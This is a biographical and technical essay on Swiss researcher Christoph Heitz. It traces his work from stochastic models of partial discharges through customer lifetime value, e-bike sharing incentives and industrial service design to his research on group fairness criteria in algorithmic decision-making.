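# Christoph Heitz: career and work on data-based decisions and algorithmic fairness

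## From theoretical physics to data-based decisions

Christoph Heitz is a professor at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) in Winterthur, Switzerland. He trained as a theoretical physicist and worked for about two decades on industrial data, production and services. Since 2019 he has focused on the ethics of artificial intelligence, especially whether decisions that rely on algorithms treat people fairly. He came to this question from engineering, having already worked on such decision systems for years.

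Heitz began studying physics at the University of Freiburg in Germany in 1986 and received his diploma in 1992. He went straight on to a doctorate in theoretical physics, which he finished in June 1996, according to his ZHAW staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Christoph Heitz*. He then worked in industry for four years before becoming a lecturer in Winterthur in 2000. In *Wertorientierung in der angewandten Forschung*, a talk about values in applied research, Heitz (2023) covered his studies and industrial years in a single line on a slide. The industrial years deserve more attention because much of his later way of working was already present in them.

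### Partial discharges

Papers from 1998 and 1999 give Heitz's address as ABB Corporate Research in Baden-Dättwil, a Swiss laboratory of the electrical engineering group ABB. He studied partial discharges, a kind of electrical fault in high-voltage equipment. The equipment's solid insulation can contain small defects, such as a gas-filled void in cast resin. When the electric field across the void gets strong enough, the gas breaks down and a small spark crosses the void without bridging the whole insulator. Engineers record these discharges to monitor equipment and detect failures.

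For each discharge, an instrument records the charge and the moment within the alternating voltage cycle, and after some minutes the engineer has a cloud of points. The engineer wants to know the physical state of the defect, but the points are hard to interpret because they reflect that state only indirectly.

Heitz (1998), in *A new stochastic model for partial discharge processes*, described the discharges as a random process with two ingredients, sudden jumps and slow drift. The quantity to follow is the internal field $E_i$, which comes from charges that earlier discharges left behind in the void. It adds to the external field $E_0(t)$ from the applied voltage. If the total field lies above a threshold and a free electron happens to be available to start the breakdown, a discharge occurs. The total field then collapses to a small residual value $E_{res}$, which means that the internal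 field jumps to $\pm E_{res} - E_0(t)$. Until the next discharge, the leftover charges leak away or recombine, and the internal field shrinks smoothly. In the simplest version it follows

$$\frac{dE_i}{dt} = -\frac{E_i}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the time constant of the decay.

Only the timing of the jumps is random. Above the threshold, a discharge happens within a short interval $dt$ with probability $c\,dt$, where $c$ measures how plentiful starting electrons are. Mathematicians call this a piecewise deterministic Markov process. "Markov" means that the next step depends only on the present state, and "piecewise deterministic" means that chance plays no part between jumps. In *Physical modelling and mathematical description of PD processes*, Heitz (1999) used the same framework for discharges inside voids, along surfaces and in the gas around a conductor (corona).

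Given $c$, $\tau$ and the fields, a model of this sort produces a pattern of points, but an engineer needs to infer the physical parameters from a measured pattern. Analysts had previously either summarised the pattern with descriptive statistics such as its skewness, which can change with the applied voltage even when the physics of the defect has not, or simulated patterns by trial and error until one looked right. By 2002 Heitz was in Winterthur, and with two researchers at the Freiburg Center of Data Analysis and Modeling he estimated the parameters directly from the measured points in *Analysis of phase-resolved partial discharge patterns of voids* (Altenburger, Heitz and Timmer, 2002).

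Their trick is a change of variable. For any guess at the parameters, one can work back from each recorded charge to the internal field just before the discharge, and then compute

$$x = E_i\, e^{t/\tau}$$

The exponential factor cancels the decay, so $x$ stays constant between discharges. In the new coordinates, the density of recorded discharges is $A(x)\,e^{-ct}$, an initial distribution multiplied by an exponential decline in time. If the guessed $\tau$ or field strength is wrong, the transformed points do not fit this product form. The algorithm therefore uses maximum likelihood to find the parameter values under which the points fit best. To get error bounds, the three researchers drew new data sets at random from the original one, repeated the estimate on each, and looked at how much the results varied.

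The error bounds matter because some patterns contain hardly any information about a parameter. In one simulated pattern, the true values were $c = 250$ per second and $\tau = 0.1$ seconds, and the method returned 249.5 and 0.098 with narrow error bounds. In another, the true $\tau$ was 10 seconds, but discharges came so often that the internal field lost only about 1% between them. The method estimated $\tau$ at 140 seconds, with a confidence interval from 5 seconds to infinity. A better algorithm would not have helped, because the data contained almost no information about the decay.

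Altenburger and colleagues then analysed 72 twenty-minute recordings of a void in epoxy resin, made over a full day at constant voltage. The estimate of $c$ changed by a factor of about 100 between day and night. They attributed this to ultraviolet light from the sun, which frees starting electrons. The change in $c$ is well established, but they also concluded that "the other physical parameters remain constant", which is compatible with their data but not shown by them. For $\tau$, the upper confidence limit was infinite in every recording, so the data exclude only values below about 2 to 4 seconds. The daytime estimates of the fields had wide margins of error and were sometimes physically impossible.

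A further simulation gave a better argument for the model. The researchers had estimated the parameters separately for positive and negative discharges. When they put both sets into one simulation, where the two polarities influence each other, it reproduced the different shapes of the two halves of the pattern. It reproduced the spread of the charges less accurately. For negative discharges in one daytime pattern, the measured variance was 14.6 and the simulated variance was 3.0. The researchers attributed this to the simplicity of the model, which reduces the discharge physics to two numbers and leaves out electrons from the void's surface. They knowingly accepted this limitation because nobody could read the parameters of the more detailed physical models directly from a measurement.

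The method also works on part of a pattern, as long as that part is in one piece and discharges are possible throughout it. An engineer can therefore analyse only a region unaffected by noise or a second defect, although the error bounds will be wider. This is useful outside the laboratory, where clean patterns are rare.

Heitz continued to work on measurement problems for some years after he left industry. His English-language ZHAW profile, *Prof. Christoph Heitz, PhD*, lists him as co-inventor on two European patents. The first, from 2007, covers a method for investigating materials. He and his two co-inventors on that patent, with others, had published a technique in 2006 that varies a sample's temperature at random while an instrument measures the heat flow. The second patent, from 2017, concerns the electrical characterisation of components. But ISSIP, a professional society for service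 innovation, credits him with 11 international patents as inventor or co-inventor, and with founding or co-founding three Swiss service companies.

### Winterthur and the institute

In 2000, Heitz joined ZHW, a university of applied sciences (*Fachhochschule* in German) that is now part of ZHAW. Such universities prepare students for professional practice, and their researchers work largely on problems that companies and public bodies bring to them. *Portrait ZHAW School of Engineering*, on ausbildung-weiterbildung.ch, lists the school's tasks as teaching, research, continuing education, services and consulting. ZHAW is one of the largest universities of applied sciences in Switzerland. In a job advertisement on jobs.ch, it reports over 14,000 students, over 11,000 participants in continuing education and about 3,700 staff.

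In 2001 Heitz became a founding member of the Institute of Data Analysis and Process Design (IDP), and he has been part of its management ever since. In his first years there, he wrote about demand forecasts for inventory control, ground traffic at Zurich airport, and the modelling of production lines. The title of a 2001 talk, "Optimization of industrial processes in an uncertain environment", describes most of this work. Planners have to order stock or schedule machines before they know the demand or processing times, and data can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

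He was a visiting professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in the academic years 2007–08 and 2012–13. In the same period he turned increasingly to services and co-founded the Swiss Institute of Service Science.

His job descriptions show how his subject shifted. ISSIP's biography, which must date from between 2012 and 2017 judging by the posts it lists, describes him as professor for Operations Management, the study of how organisations produce goods and deliver services. In his 2023 talk, Heitz listed himself under computer science in a project team that also included philosophers and social scientists. Today he heads a research group called "Maintenance, Mobility, AI & Society". ZHAW's *Institute of Data Analysis and Process Design (IDP)* lists the group's fields as predictive maintenance, mobility solutions and "socially aligned systems".

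Heitz still teaches one of his earlier subjects, Service Operations Management, to master's students. He also offers a course on algorithmic fairness to bachelor's students in computer science and data science. He has been on the core team of ZHAW Digital, the university's digitalisation initiative, since 2020, and he sits on the management board of the Swiss Centre for Responsible AI.

The institute also changed its name from IDP to Institute for Data Science (IDS) as of January 2026, a change approved by the University of Applied Sciences Council and announced in ZHAW's *Creating value from data*. The new name drops "process design", which referred to factories and workflows.

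### Prediction and decision rule

In the 2023 talk, Heitz summed up his research at the institute as *datenbasierte Entscheidungssysteme* (data-based decision systems). Such a system has two parts. A prediction estimates, from data, something the decision-maker does not yet know, and a decision rule sets what to do for each predicted value.

The 2002 discharge analysis contains only the first part. It gives an engineer estimates of $c$ and $\tau$ with error bounds. The engineer must still decide whether to take the equipment out of service, which depends on what a repair and a breakdown would cost.

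A lender's problem shows both parts in a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose that a loan earns the lender 10 if the borrower repays and loses 90 if the borrower does not. For each applicant a statistical model estimates the probability of repayment, $p$. The expected profit from lending is then

$$10p - 90(1-p) = 100p - 90$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than 0.9. A lender who wants the highest profit and has enough money for every applicant who qualifies therefore lends only above 0.9. An applicant with $p = 0.85$ would very probably repay but gets no loan, because a default is so expensive that the lender would lose 5 on average. For any gain $G$ and loss $L$, the threshold is $L/(G+L)$.

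The 0.9 threshold comes from the two payoffs and the aim of maximising profit, not from the applicant data or the model. A public development bank might face the same possible loss of 90 but value a repaid loan at 30, because it counts the benefit to the borrower's business as well as the interest. Its threshold would be 90/120, or 0.75, so it would lend to the applicant with $p = 0.85$. The two lenders can therefore make different decisions about him even if they use the same model and agree on how likely he is to repay. A third lender, with funds for only a hundred loans, might rank all applicants and lend to the top hundred without setting a threshold in advance.

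The prediction can also change while the rule stays fixed. If the first lender adds the applicant's account history to the model and the estimate rises from 0.85 to 0.93, the applicant now gets a loan under the same threshold. A prediction can also be wrong regardless of the lender's aim. Suppose the model estimates a repayment probability of 0.92 for a group of applicants of whom only 88% will repay. The lender follows the rule, which is right for a lender who wants profit, and lends to all of them, but loses an average of 2 per loan because the model's estimate is too high.

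In practice, different people often make the two choices. A data scientist builds the model and judges it by its accuracy, while a manager sets the threshold and is responsible for the results. Heitz later brought this division of labour into his work on fairness, in a 2024 article with Teresa Scantamburlo and Joachim Baumann. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* argues that fairness requires more than a fair prediction model.

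## Creating value from data in services

Before he turned to fairness, Heitz spent more than a decade studying what service businesses can learn from data about their customers and machines, and how that knowledge can create value for both the firm and its customers. In lending, for example, a lender who predicts repayment better earns more from the same money. The data can also benefit an applicant who gets a loan only because his account history raised his estimated chance of repaying.

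Much of this work concerns smart services, which rely on data from equipment, customers or processes. A machine maker might analyse sensor readings from a customer's machine and send a technician before a part fails. This only helps if the customer shares the readings and stops the machine in time for the repair. Researchers call this value co-creation because the provider and customer produce the service's value together.

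### What a customer is worth

Heitz's work on customer data began with the provider's side. Customer lifetime value is the total profit that a firm can expect from a customer, with later profits discounted because money now is worth more than money later. Fader and Hardie (2017), in *Exploring the Distribution of Customer Lifetime Value (in Contractual Settings)*, write it as a sum over the years of a subscription, with the first payment at once. If the customer brings in a margin $m$ each year and renews with the same probability $r$ every time, and the yearly discount rate is $d$, the sum is

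$$CLV = m\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{r}{1+d}\right)^t = m\,\frac{1+d}{1+d-r}$$

With a margin of 100, a retention rate of 0.8 and a discount rate of 0.1, a customer is worth 110/0.3, or about 367. At a retention rate of 0.9, the same customer is worth 550.

The formula's weakness is that it treats $r$ as constant. Fader and Hardie (2010), in *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, imagine a firm that gains 10,000 subscribers a year. A third of them renew each year with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5, but the firm cannot tell the two groups apart. Because the less loyal customers leave sooner, the renewal rate of each year's intake climbs from 63% at the first renewal to 80% at the fourth, although no individual becomes more loyal. After five years, an analyst who applies the overall rate of 69% to everyone values the customer base at $4.9 million. The correct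 figure is $7.9 million, so the estimate is 38% too low.

*Modelling customer lifetime value in contractual settings* (Heitz, Dettling and Ruckstuhl, 2011) addresses a further problem that contracts create. Many contracts have a minimum duration or allow cancellation only on certain dates, so the chance that a customer leaves next week depends on how long the contract has already run. In the paper's simplest example, a contract has a minimum term of one year and yields a profit of 1 per year, without discounting. Half of the customers cancel at the end of the first year, and the others stay for another five years on average.

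A new customer is worth 3.5, the average of 1 and 6. Just before the first year ends, the customer is worth only 2.5, because the first year's profit has already been earned and the remaining profit will be either 0 or 5. A customer who lets the cancellation date pass is worth 5. The usual models of the time, Markov chains, ignore the age of the contract and so give 3.5 throughout. That value is right on the first day, 40% too high at the end of the first year and 30% too low from then on.

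Heitz and his two co-authors, both statisticians at the same institute, replaced the Markov chain with a semi-Markov model, which keeps track of the time $T$ that a customer has spent in the current state. A state is a type of contract, or no contract at all. For each state, a hazard function gives the probability of leaving at the next time step, given $T$. A second set of probabilities describes where the customer goes after leaving. The value $J_i$ of a customer who has just entered state $i$ is then

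$$J_i = \frac{c_i}{1-\alpha}(1-x_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} y_{ij}J_j$$

where $c_i$ is the profit per period and $\alpha$ is the discount factor for one period. The quantity $x_i$ is the average discount that applies at the moment of leaving, so the first term is the expected profit until then. The second term adds the value of each possible next state, weighted by its probability and discounted through $y_{ij}$. With one such equation per state, a computer can solve for all the values at once. A final step adjusts for the time a customer has already spent in the present state.

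They applied the model to a major Swiss newspaper, using the contract histories of 444,778 customers from January 2002 to April 2008. The newspaper sold 12-week test subscriptions at a reduced price and sometimes gave away four-week trials, then tried to sell these customers a regular subscription. In the study's units, a regular subscriber brought in 8 per week and a test subscriber 1, while a free trial cost 5. Subscribers won through these campaigns were much more likely to cancel in the first two years than those who had signed up on their own. Even a semi-Markov model does not account for what happened before the current state, so the researchers had to split the original four states into eight to separate customers with different histories.

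For regular subscribers won through a campaign, the Markov value was up to 40% lower than the semi-Markov value. For former subscribers it was sometimes several times too high, because people who left long ago seldom come back. The errors were about as large as the differences between customers, and Heitz and colleagues called the Markov results "practically worthless". However, the case compares the two models with each other, not with the newspaper's later profits. The evidence for the semi-Markov model is that cancellation rates in the data clearly changed with time, which a Markov chain cannot represent.

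The data also don't show why long-standing subscribers cancel less. They may have grown attached to the newspaper, or the less loyal subscribers may already have left, as in Fader and Hardie's example. The reason hardly matters for valuing today's customers, but it matters a great deal to a manager who wants to keep wavering subscribers with a discount, because those who stay may not become loyal.

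### Moving e-bikes with the help of their riders

Lifetime value measures what a customer is worth to the firm, and a minimum term can raise it without improving the service. In his next large project, Heitz looked for a gain that riders and the operator could share. In 2017, the insurance company La Mobilière launched smide, later Bond Mobility, Zurich's first free-floating e-bike system, in which riders find a bike by smartphone and may leave it anywhere within the service area. Heitz led the accompanying research project, which had a budget of CHF 444,287 and funding from the Swiss innovation agency CTI, according to ZHAW's *Development of a freefloating e-bike sharing service with user co-production*. The bike maker myStromer was also a partner.

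Free-floating bike-sharing systems need no docking stations, but collecting bikes from all over a city is expensive. Bikes end up where nobody wants them partly because many people ride in the same direction at certain hours. In *User-based Redistribution in Free-floating Bike Sharing Systems*, Heitz, Etschmann and colleagues (2018) found a second cause that operates even when demand is the same everywhere. They simulated an area of 3 by 3 kilometres, divided into 100-metre cells, in which each user walks up to two cells in any direction to reach a bike.

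Large empty areas still formed. People inside an empty area walk to its edge and take the bikes there, so the area grows. A bike left in the middle attracts all the demand around it and is soon taken. When the researchers simulated users who did not walk, the bikes stayed much more evenly spread. With users who walked, 100 bikes met 82% of requests, and it took about 250 to meet 95%.

The remedy was to reward riders for leaving bikes where others would soon need them. For each location, the researchers estimated the time $Z$ until a request would fail if nobody dropped a bike there. They defined the value of a drop-off as $v = 1/E(Z)$, where $E(Z)$ is the expected value of $Z$. A bike left where a failure is expected in ten minutes thus has six times the value of one left where a failure is expected in an hour. The estimate depends on demand and on the number of bikes already within walking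 distance.

Every rider can see the rewards before setting off, so the operator also pays people who would have gone to the rewarded place anyway. A personal offer at the end of the ride could avoid this. But a visible reward can also persuade someone to take a bike instead of the tram. The simulation included these extra trips as well as riders who park a short walk from their destination to earn more. If 30% of riders shifted their parking spot and the rewards generated 10% more trips, the operator needed only half as many bikes for the same service level. With 20% of riders shifting their parking spot and no extra trips, the system achieved half of the possible effect.

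In a field test in autumn 2017, smide offered 5 to 15 free minutes for drop-offs at certain places, which produced about 10% more trips. The 30% was an assumption, because the researchers had not yet measured how many riders would park elsewhere. They also reported savings of eight times the cost of the rewards but did not show the calculation.

A second paper, *Designing Value Co-creation for a Free-Floating e-Bike-Sharing System* (Heitz, Blume and colleagues, 2020), supplied the missing measurements of both responses from a 13-week field test. With these measurements in the simulation, the same service level required 30% fewer bikes, the lower end of the first paper's 30–50% range. In a presentation for business customers, the operator, smide (2018), promised 66% fewer bikes for identical availability. The 30% reduction is still a calculation, but it deserves more trust because it rests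 on the measured behaviour of real riders.

The second paper also explains how the team arrived at the design. Social researchers studied what riders valued, how they responded to incentives and how the operator should communicate with them. Operations researchers then calculated how each version of the reward system would affect riders and the operator. Both kinds of research were needed, because a reward that looks optimal in a simulation does not work if riders ignore it. Riders who move a bike earn free minutes, other riders find bikes more easily, and the operator spends less on vans and bikes.

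Heitz later led a similar project on free-floating car sharing, with Maike Scherrer as co-leader. Innosuisse, the successor to CTI, funded the project, which had a budget of CHF 574,000, according to ZHAW's *User-based redistribution for free-floating car sharing*. Its results include a 2023 model of how demand for shared cars varies by place and time.

### Industrial services and maintenance

Heitz and Jürg Meierhofer, a colleague at the ZHAW School of Engineering, extended the question of shared value to manufacturers. A small company that makes machines often does not want to pay for sensors, data storage and analysts before it knows what a data-based service will bring in, but it can usually measure the benefit only once the service is running. A model that estimates the value beforehand would help it decide whether to invest.

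In *On the Value of Data*, Meierhofer, Benedech and Heitz (2022) propose a design method that maximises value for the provider and the customer simultaneously, which mathematicians call multi-objective optimisation. Suppose a machine maker can offer remote alarms, worth 20 to the customer and 10 to itself, or predictive maintenance, worth 35 and 25. Predictive maintenance is better for both, so the alarms can be ruled out. A third option, a guarantee that the machine will run, is worth 60 to the customer but only 15 to the maker, which bears the risk of breakdowns. The customer would prefer the guarantee and the maker would prefer predictive maintenance. But if the customer pays 15 more for the guarantee, the values become 45 and 30, and both prefer it. A maker that considered only its own profit at the original prices would have chosen predictive maintenance and missed this option.

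*On the value of data in industrial services* (Meierhofer and Heitz, 2023) starts from this quantitative model and compares it with cases from companies. It draws on service-dominant logic, a theory from marketing research that treats value as something provider and customer create for each other. The theory calls resources that act on other resources, such as technology or human skills, operant resources. For example, a technician who can interpret a sensor reading may use it to prevent a breakdown. Meierhofer and Heitz therefore ask how a firm should rearrange such resources to create the most value. They contribute a way of designing services, but have no measurements of customer behaviour comparable to the bike project's 13 weeks of data.

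Heitz applied the same thinking to asset management, which deals with how an organisation buys, maintains and replaces its equipment. In talks and papers from 2013 onwards, several of them with Lilach Goren Huber and Jörg Sigrist, he argued that maintenance departments, which traditionally try to keep costs down, should maximise the value their equipment creates. This is harder when the value is not money. Safety equipment on a motorway, for example, earns nothing, but its failure puts drivers at risk. In 2019, Heitz and three co-authors developed a maintenance method for the Swiss Federal Roads Office that takes into account both the risk to road users and the operating costs.

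### Two networks

Most of these projects needed a company with data and a problem to solve, and Heitz helped build two organisations that bring companies and researchers together. The first was the Swiss Institute of Service Science. The institute was founded in 2008 according to ISSIP, but ZHAW lists Heitz as its co-founder and president from 2007 to 2017. Its more than 40 researchers from management, engineering and the social sciences helped Swiss service companies develop and deliver better services.

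The second is the Swiss Alliance for Data-Intensive Services, now called the data innovation alliance. ZHAW dates Heitz's role as co-founder and president from 2017, which is probably the founding year, and still listed him as president in June 2026. The alliance used its old name until at least 2020, when it published a code of ethics for data-based business. Its members are companies and universities. According to *data innovation alliance*, its entry on the Swiss job site jobup.ch, the network aims to turn data science and AI research into market-ready products. It runs the Innovation Booster Artificial Intelligence programme and several expert groups, including one on data ethics with Heitz as academic lead.

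The alliance also hosts the Swiss Conference on Data Science, where Heitz and his co-authors have presented much of their work. The 2022 proceedings contain Heitz's paper with Meierhofer and Benedech on the value of data, and one by Joachim Baumann and Heitz on group fairness in decisions that rely on predictions.

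## What makes an algorithmic decision fair

Heitz's earlier work dealt with services in which better data could benefit both the provider and the customer. A system that decides on loans, jobs or parole has to turn some people away, and it may turn away far more from one group than from another. From about 2019, Heitz worked on this problem with philosophers and engineers in two funded projects.

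Innosuisse funded the smaller project, which had a budget of CHF 178,000. The project team developed a method for advising companies on fair decision algorithms, according to ZHAW's *Algorithmic Fairness in data-based decision making*. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the larger project, which had a budget of CHF 619,808. According to ZHAW's *Socially acceptable AI and fairness trade-offs in predictive analytics*, this project combined computer science and theories of justice with empirical research on what people consider fair, mainly in employment and education.

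The philosopher Michele Loi was deputy leader of the first project and co-leader of the second, and co-wrote most of the papers on the moral meaning of fairness criteria. Eleonora Viganò of the University of Zurich also worked on the ethical arguments. Corinna Hertweck and Joachim Baumann, both of ZHAW and the University of Zurich, connected these arguments with the mathematics. Anikó Hannák, a professor at the University of Zurich, contributed to the work on optimal decision rules and supervised Baumann's doctorate. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann thanked Heitz for "countless brainstorming sessions" about fairer models. Ulrich Leicht-Deobald co-led the National Science Foundation project, and Markus Christen was on its team. The project's partners were the University of St. Gallen and the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative.

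### COMPAS and the conflict between criteria

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Heitz, 2020) introduces the problem through COMPAS, a program that scores offenders in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Judges can use the score when they decide on release. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that, among offenders who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black offenders as high risk, but only 23% of white offenders. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) recounts the reply of the program's maker, Northpointe, which argued that one should compare how often black and white people with the same rating reoffend, and that COMPAS was fair by this standard.

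Both comparisons seem reasonable, and Heitz used school sports to explain why they can give different results. If girls and boys need the same throwing distance for a 6, the top grade in Switzerland, the rules are equal but girls have a worse chance of a good grade. Different distances would equalise the chances but make the rules unequal. Heitz concluded that someone has to decide which kind of fairness an algorithm should ensure, and that this is an ethical decision, not a technical one.

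The usual group fairness criteria compare different things. In the table, $D=1$ means an applicant gets a loan, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay it, $R$ is the predicted score, and $A$ is the group.

| Criterion | Must be equal across groups | Meaning for loans |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | $P(D=1\mid A)$ | Share of applicants who get a loan |
| Equality of opportunity | $P(D=1\mid Y=1,A)$ | Share of good payers who get a loan |
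| Separation | The above and $P(D=1\mid Y=0,A)$ | Also the share of defaulters who get a loan |
| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1\mid D=1,A)$ | Share of borrowers who repay |
| Sufficiency | The above and $P(Y=1\mid D=0,A)$ | Also the share of refused applicants who would have repaid |
| Calibration between groups | $P(Y=1\mid R=r,A)$ for every $r$ | Share of good payers among applicants with the same score |

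ProPublica's figures concern separation, and Northpointe's reply concerns sufficiency.

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A 60 of them would repay, and in group B 30. With a perfect predictor, the lender identifies these people and lends only to them. The approval rates are 60% and 30%, which violates statistical parity. But everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does, so the lender satisfies all the other criteria in the table. If the lender instead approved 45 people in each group, it would achieve statistical parity, but it would refuse 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 15 people in group B who would not.

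Real predictors make mistakes, and then the other criteria conflict too. Suppose the lender approves 80% of the good payers and 20% of the defaulters in each group, which satisfies separation. In group A, 48 good payers and 8 defaulters get a loan, so 86% of borrowers repay. In group B, 24 good payers and 14 defaulters get one, so only 63% repay. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that if the groups repay at different rates and the predictor is imperfect, no score can be calibrated within each group and also have equal error rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a recent overview, agrees with Heitz that practitioners therefore have to choose the ethical trade-off in each case.

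### Benefits, claims and just distributions

To make this choice explicit, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, break it into four smaller ones. One must decide how much a decision benefits or harms the people it affects, which groups to compare, which people have equal claims to the benefit, and what distribution would be just. If $U$ is the benefit and $J$ is the feature that separates people with different claims, equality between two groups means

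$$E(U\mid J=j, A=0) = E(U\mid J=j, A=1)$$

In the loan example, the lender approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other, but everyone who would repay gets a loan. The lender is unfair if all applicants have the same claim to a loan and would benefit equally from one, because the approval rates differ. The lender is fair if only people who would repay have a claim, because all of them get loans in both groups. The standard fairness criteria all contain unstated assumptions of this kind. Equality of opportunity, for instance, ignores what happens to people who default.

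All the standard criteria also require equality, which can sometimes be achieved only by making everyone worse off. Baumann and colleagues therefore allow other patterns, such as maximin, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Their example is a cancer drug that causes severe side effects in some patients. A patient loses no years of healthy life if the drug works without side effects, 0.4 years without treatment, and 0.8 years if side effects occur. If $p$ is the probability of avoiding side effects, a treated patient loses $0.8(1-p)$ years on average, so the treatment is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.5.

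Suppose the hospital already treats exactly these patients, and that minority patients suffer side effects more often and therefore get the drug less often. To reach statistical parity, the hospital must either treat minority patients with $p$ below 0.5 or refuse majority patients with $p$ above 0.5. Either change harms the patients concerned. For example, a minority patient with $p=0.3$ would have an expected loss of 0.56 with the drug instead of 0.4 without it. This result depends on how bad the side effects are. If they meant a loss of only 0.5, patients would benefit from the drug whenever $p$ was above 0.2, and treating more minority patients would help them.

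In a companion paper, *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) score each possible decision rule for fairness and for the decision-maker's gain. They keep only the rules that no other rule beats on both scores, and the decision-maker then chooses how much gain to give up for fairness. Neither paper determines what a bank or hospital should do, but people who disagree can use them to find out which of the choices they disagree about.

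### Cases that break general rules

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) examined the most natural candidate for a simple rule about when to demand statistical parity. They developed it from earlier work by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues. The rule requires statistical parity if and only if all groups have the same potential at birth and either injustice or biased measurement has since created differences. For example, if members of one group have weaker CVs because they cannot afford unpaid internships, then under this rule employers should hire from all groups at the same rate.

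Their first counterexample involves a severe congenital disorder. All groups have the same natural risk, but discrimination has left mothers in one group too poor to move away from polluting factories, so their children develop the disorder more often. A therapy before birth cures it but causes migraines about once a month. If a perfect test identifies the affected children and doctors treat only them, treatment rates differ between the groups because of an injustice. Yet nobody has reason to want a different decision, because the affected children are better off with the therapy and the others would get only the migraines.

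The second counterexample concerns rescue drones after a flood. A drone saves more people in the densely populated city, where one group mostly lives, than in the suburbs, where the other does. If the operators maximise the number of lives saved, city residents may have ten times the chance of rescue. No injustice led the groups to live where they do, but Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has the same claim to rescue and that statistical parity should therefore count. They admit that this case is less robust, because drones sent to the suburbs save fewer people, and they would accept a compromise. The first case is enough to show that an unjust cause does not always call for statistical parity, but the claim that parity can matter without any injustice depends on this weaker example.

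In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) applied a similar method to calibration between groups. They equated unfairness with discrimination, as the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines it. Roughly, someone discriminates if they treat people worse because they belong to a socially important group, and this type of act leaves members of the group worse off than others.

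In the first case, Ann and Bob use a film recommender whose score is supposed to be the probability $p$ that they will like a film. A film they like is worth 1 to them, a film they dislike −1, and not watching 0. The expected benefit of watching is $2p-1$, so they should watch only if $p$ is above 0.5. Ann's scores are correct, but the recommender gives men wrong scores. Bob therefore watches films he will probably dislike and misses others he would enjoy. If this happens to men generally, the recommender discriminates against them.

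Equal error rates would not solve the problem. Men and women might receive the same number of bad recommendations, but if the true probability is about 0.1 for the men's films and 0.4 for the women's, each bad recommendation leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by only 0.2.

In the second case, a judge deciding on parole sees only "high risk" or "low risk" for each prisoner. The labels come from a calibrated score, with different thresholds for men and women that make the error rates equal. The same label then corresponds to different reoffending rates for men and women, so the labels are not calibrated between groups. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend face this harm equally often, so Loi and Heitz see no discrimination.

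This conclusion depends on who is included in the average. When the average covers all prisoners, the group with fewer reoffenders suffers more wrongful detention per person, even if error rates are equal. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this and argue that separate averages can be justified if reoffenders and non-reoffenders deserve different treatment. Someone who rejects that view could still accept the film case, but would need another example to show that fairness does not always require calibration.

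### Coins and people

The philosopher Brian Hedden made the more radical objection that most criteria of group fairness are not necessary for fairness. In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues summarise his argument and then reply to it.

Hedden imagines that everyone gets a coin to toss once, labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor that reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5 seems perfectly fair. The people then go into two rooms. In a simplified version, half the coins in the first room have a 0.9 chance of heads and half have 0.1, while the chances in the second room are 0.6 and 0.4. In each room, half the coins land heads. But among people whose coins land tails, the predictor wrongly predicted heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. In Hedden's own version, the predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria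 he examined and satisfies only calibration. If the predictor is fair, none of the ten can be necessary for fairness.

Viganò and colleagues accept this for coins, whose labels depend on nobody else. Predictions about people usually rely on data about other people. Nobody can release a prisoner a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, so the developers of COMPAS used records of thousands of other defendants. Viganò and colleagues consider this morally problematic because it treats a person as a member of a category rather than as an individual. The same problem arises when a car insurer bases a driver's premium on the accidents of other people her age, but not when it uses her own record.

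They do not want to forbid such predictions, which can have large benefits. But the benefits might justify the predictions only if the harm from wrong ones falls proportionately on different groups, and a criterion such as separation might be the way to ensure this. Hedden's coin example cannot rule that out. The reply therefore leaves open that such criteria may be necessary for fairness, but does not establish that any particular one is.

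It also relies on a distinction between individual evidence and generalisations, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer contested by arguing that individual evidence depends on generalisations too. Viganò and colleagues answer that one can generalise from a single person's history, just as one can from a thousand tosses of the same coin. This answer works less well for the driver, because an insurer can hardly know how much weight to give one past accident without data on other drivers. According to *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), philosophers have found few of the criteria to be possibly necessary for fairness and none to be sufficient.

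### When a criterion favours the less promising

A fairness criterion can also have strange effects when a profit-seeking lender follows it. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz calculated the most profitable decision rule under sufficiency and under each of its two halves. Other researchers had already shown that under statistical parity and equality of opportunity, the most profitable rule is to set a minimum probability of repayment for each group. Under predictive parity, which requires the same share of borrowers to repay in each group, the most profitable rule sometimes sets a maximum instead, so the lender rejects the applicants most likely to repay.

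Suppose that six applicants from one group have repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.65. To match the other group, the lender needs the applicants it accepts to average 0.55. Fixing this average also fixes the average expected profit per loan, so the lender wants to make as many loans as possible. The largest selection that averages 0.55 is the last four applicants, so the lender refuses the two who are most likely to repay.

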